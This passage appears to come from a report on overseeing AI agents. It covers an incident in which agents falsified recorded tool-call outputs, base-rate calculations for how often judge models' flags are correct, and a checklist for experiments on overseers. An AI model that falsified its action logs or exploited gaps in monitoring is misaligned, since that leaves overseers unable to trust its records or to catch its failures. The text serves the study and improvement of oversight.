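At least 96 of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but more careful falsification might have escaped them. An action log is therefore reliable evidence only if the agent can't alter the software that produces it.

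To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Anyone with two independent records of the same events can use this method to estimate how complete one of them is.

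The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation, which would also trace the behavior to its origins in training, could take weeks or months. An experiment on incident review could give people a large set of transcripts with some records missing, a model to help them read, and a deadline. The experimenter would know what had happened and would compare people's conclusions with it. The set would need to be too large for one person to read in full, because that is the main difficulty in reviewing an incident.

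### How rare failures change the meaning of a flag

Most monitored sessions contain no serious failure, which makes false alarms much more common than benchmark scores suggest. In the *AgentHorizon* tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90% of failures and accepted 71.8% of successes. Here is what those rates would produce on 1,000 episodes of which 50 failed:

| Reference label | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
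|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Succeeded | 268 | 682 | 950 |
| Total | 313 | 687 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 313 flags, about 14%, are correct. These rates come from a benchmark where 57% of the items were failures, and about 81% of the judge's flags there were correct. For half of the flags to be correct in the deployment example, the judge could wrongly flag no more than 4.7% of the successes.

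Reviewing only the flagged episodes would still save work. At 20 minutes per review, it would take about 104 hours, compared with 333 hours for all episodes. But so many false flags could tire reviewers.

These rates come from the benchmark's deliberately difficult items. On the easier items, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 92.6%. If it made errors equally often on successes and failures, it would catch 46 of the 50 failures and wrongly flag 70 successes, so about 40% of its flags would be correct. The benchmark's failures are also all near misses, so a planning calculation should use error rates measured on the deployment's own episodes.

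Live supervisors face the same problem. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of 25 successful episodes and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1 of 25. At those rates, Luna would intervene needlessly in about 304 of 950 successful episodes and Haiku in about 38. But 25 episodes are too few for a reliable estimate, and Haiku's true rate could be as high as 20%.

### A checklist for the experiment

1. *Information:* Give overseers what they would have at the moment of decision, in the display they would actually use. Remove later steps and the outcome unless they would know them. Include the gaps and false claims that real records contain.
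2. *Time:* Set the same deadline as in use, and include any other work that would compete for the overseer's attention. Give a judge model the same limits on tokens and tool calls.
3. *Failure rate:* Measure error rates on a set with enough failures, then recalculate the share of correct flags for the rate expected in use. With human overseers, also run some sessions in which failures are rare, because people may check less carefully when almost everything is fine.
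4. *Stakes:* Make mistakes costly in roughly the right proportions, for example by deducting more points for a missed deletion than for an unnecessary pause. Record which actions the overseer could still have prevented or reversed.
5. *Expertise:* Recruit people who know the task, the software and the agent about as well as the real overseers do. A programmer who wrote the original code may notice a changed rule that a newcomer would miss.
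6. *A richer view as a ceiling:* Have a separate group judge the same episodes with the complete trajectory and a comparison of the environment before and after, without the time limit. If this group catches many more failures, the view or the deadline used in deployment is probably hiding them. If it does no better, check whether these overseers used the extra evidence before concluding that the smaller view is sufficient.
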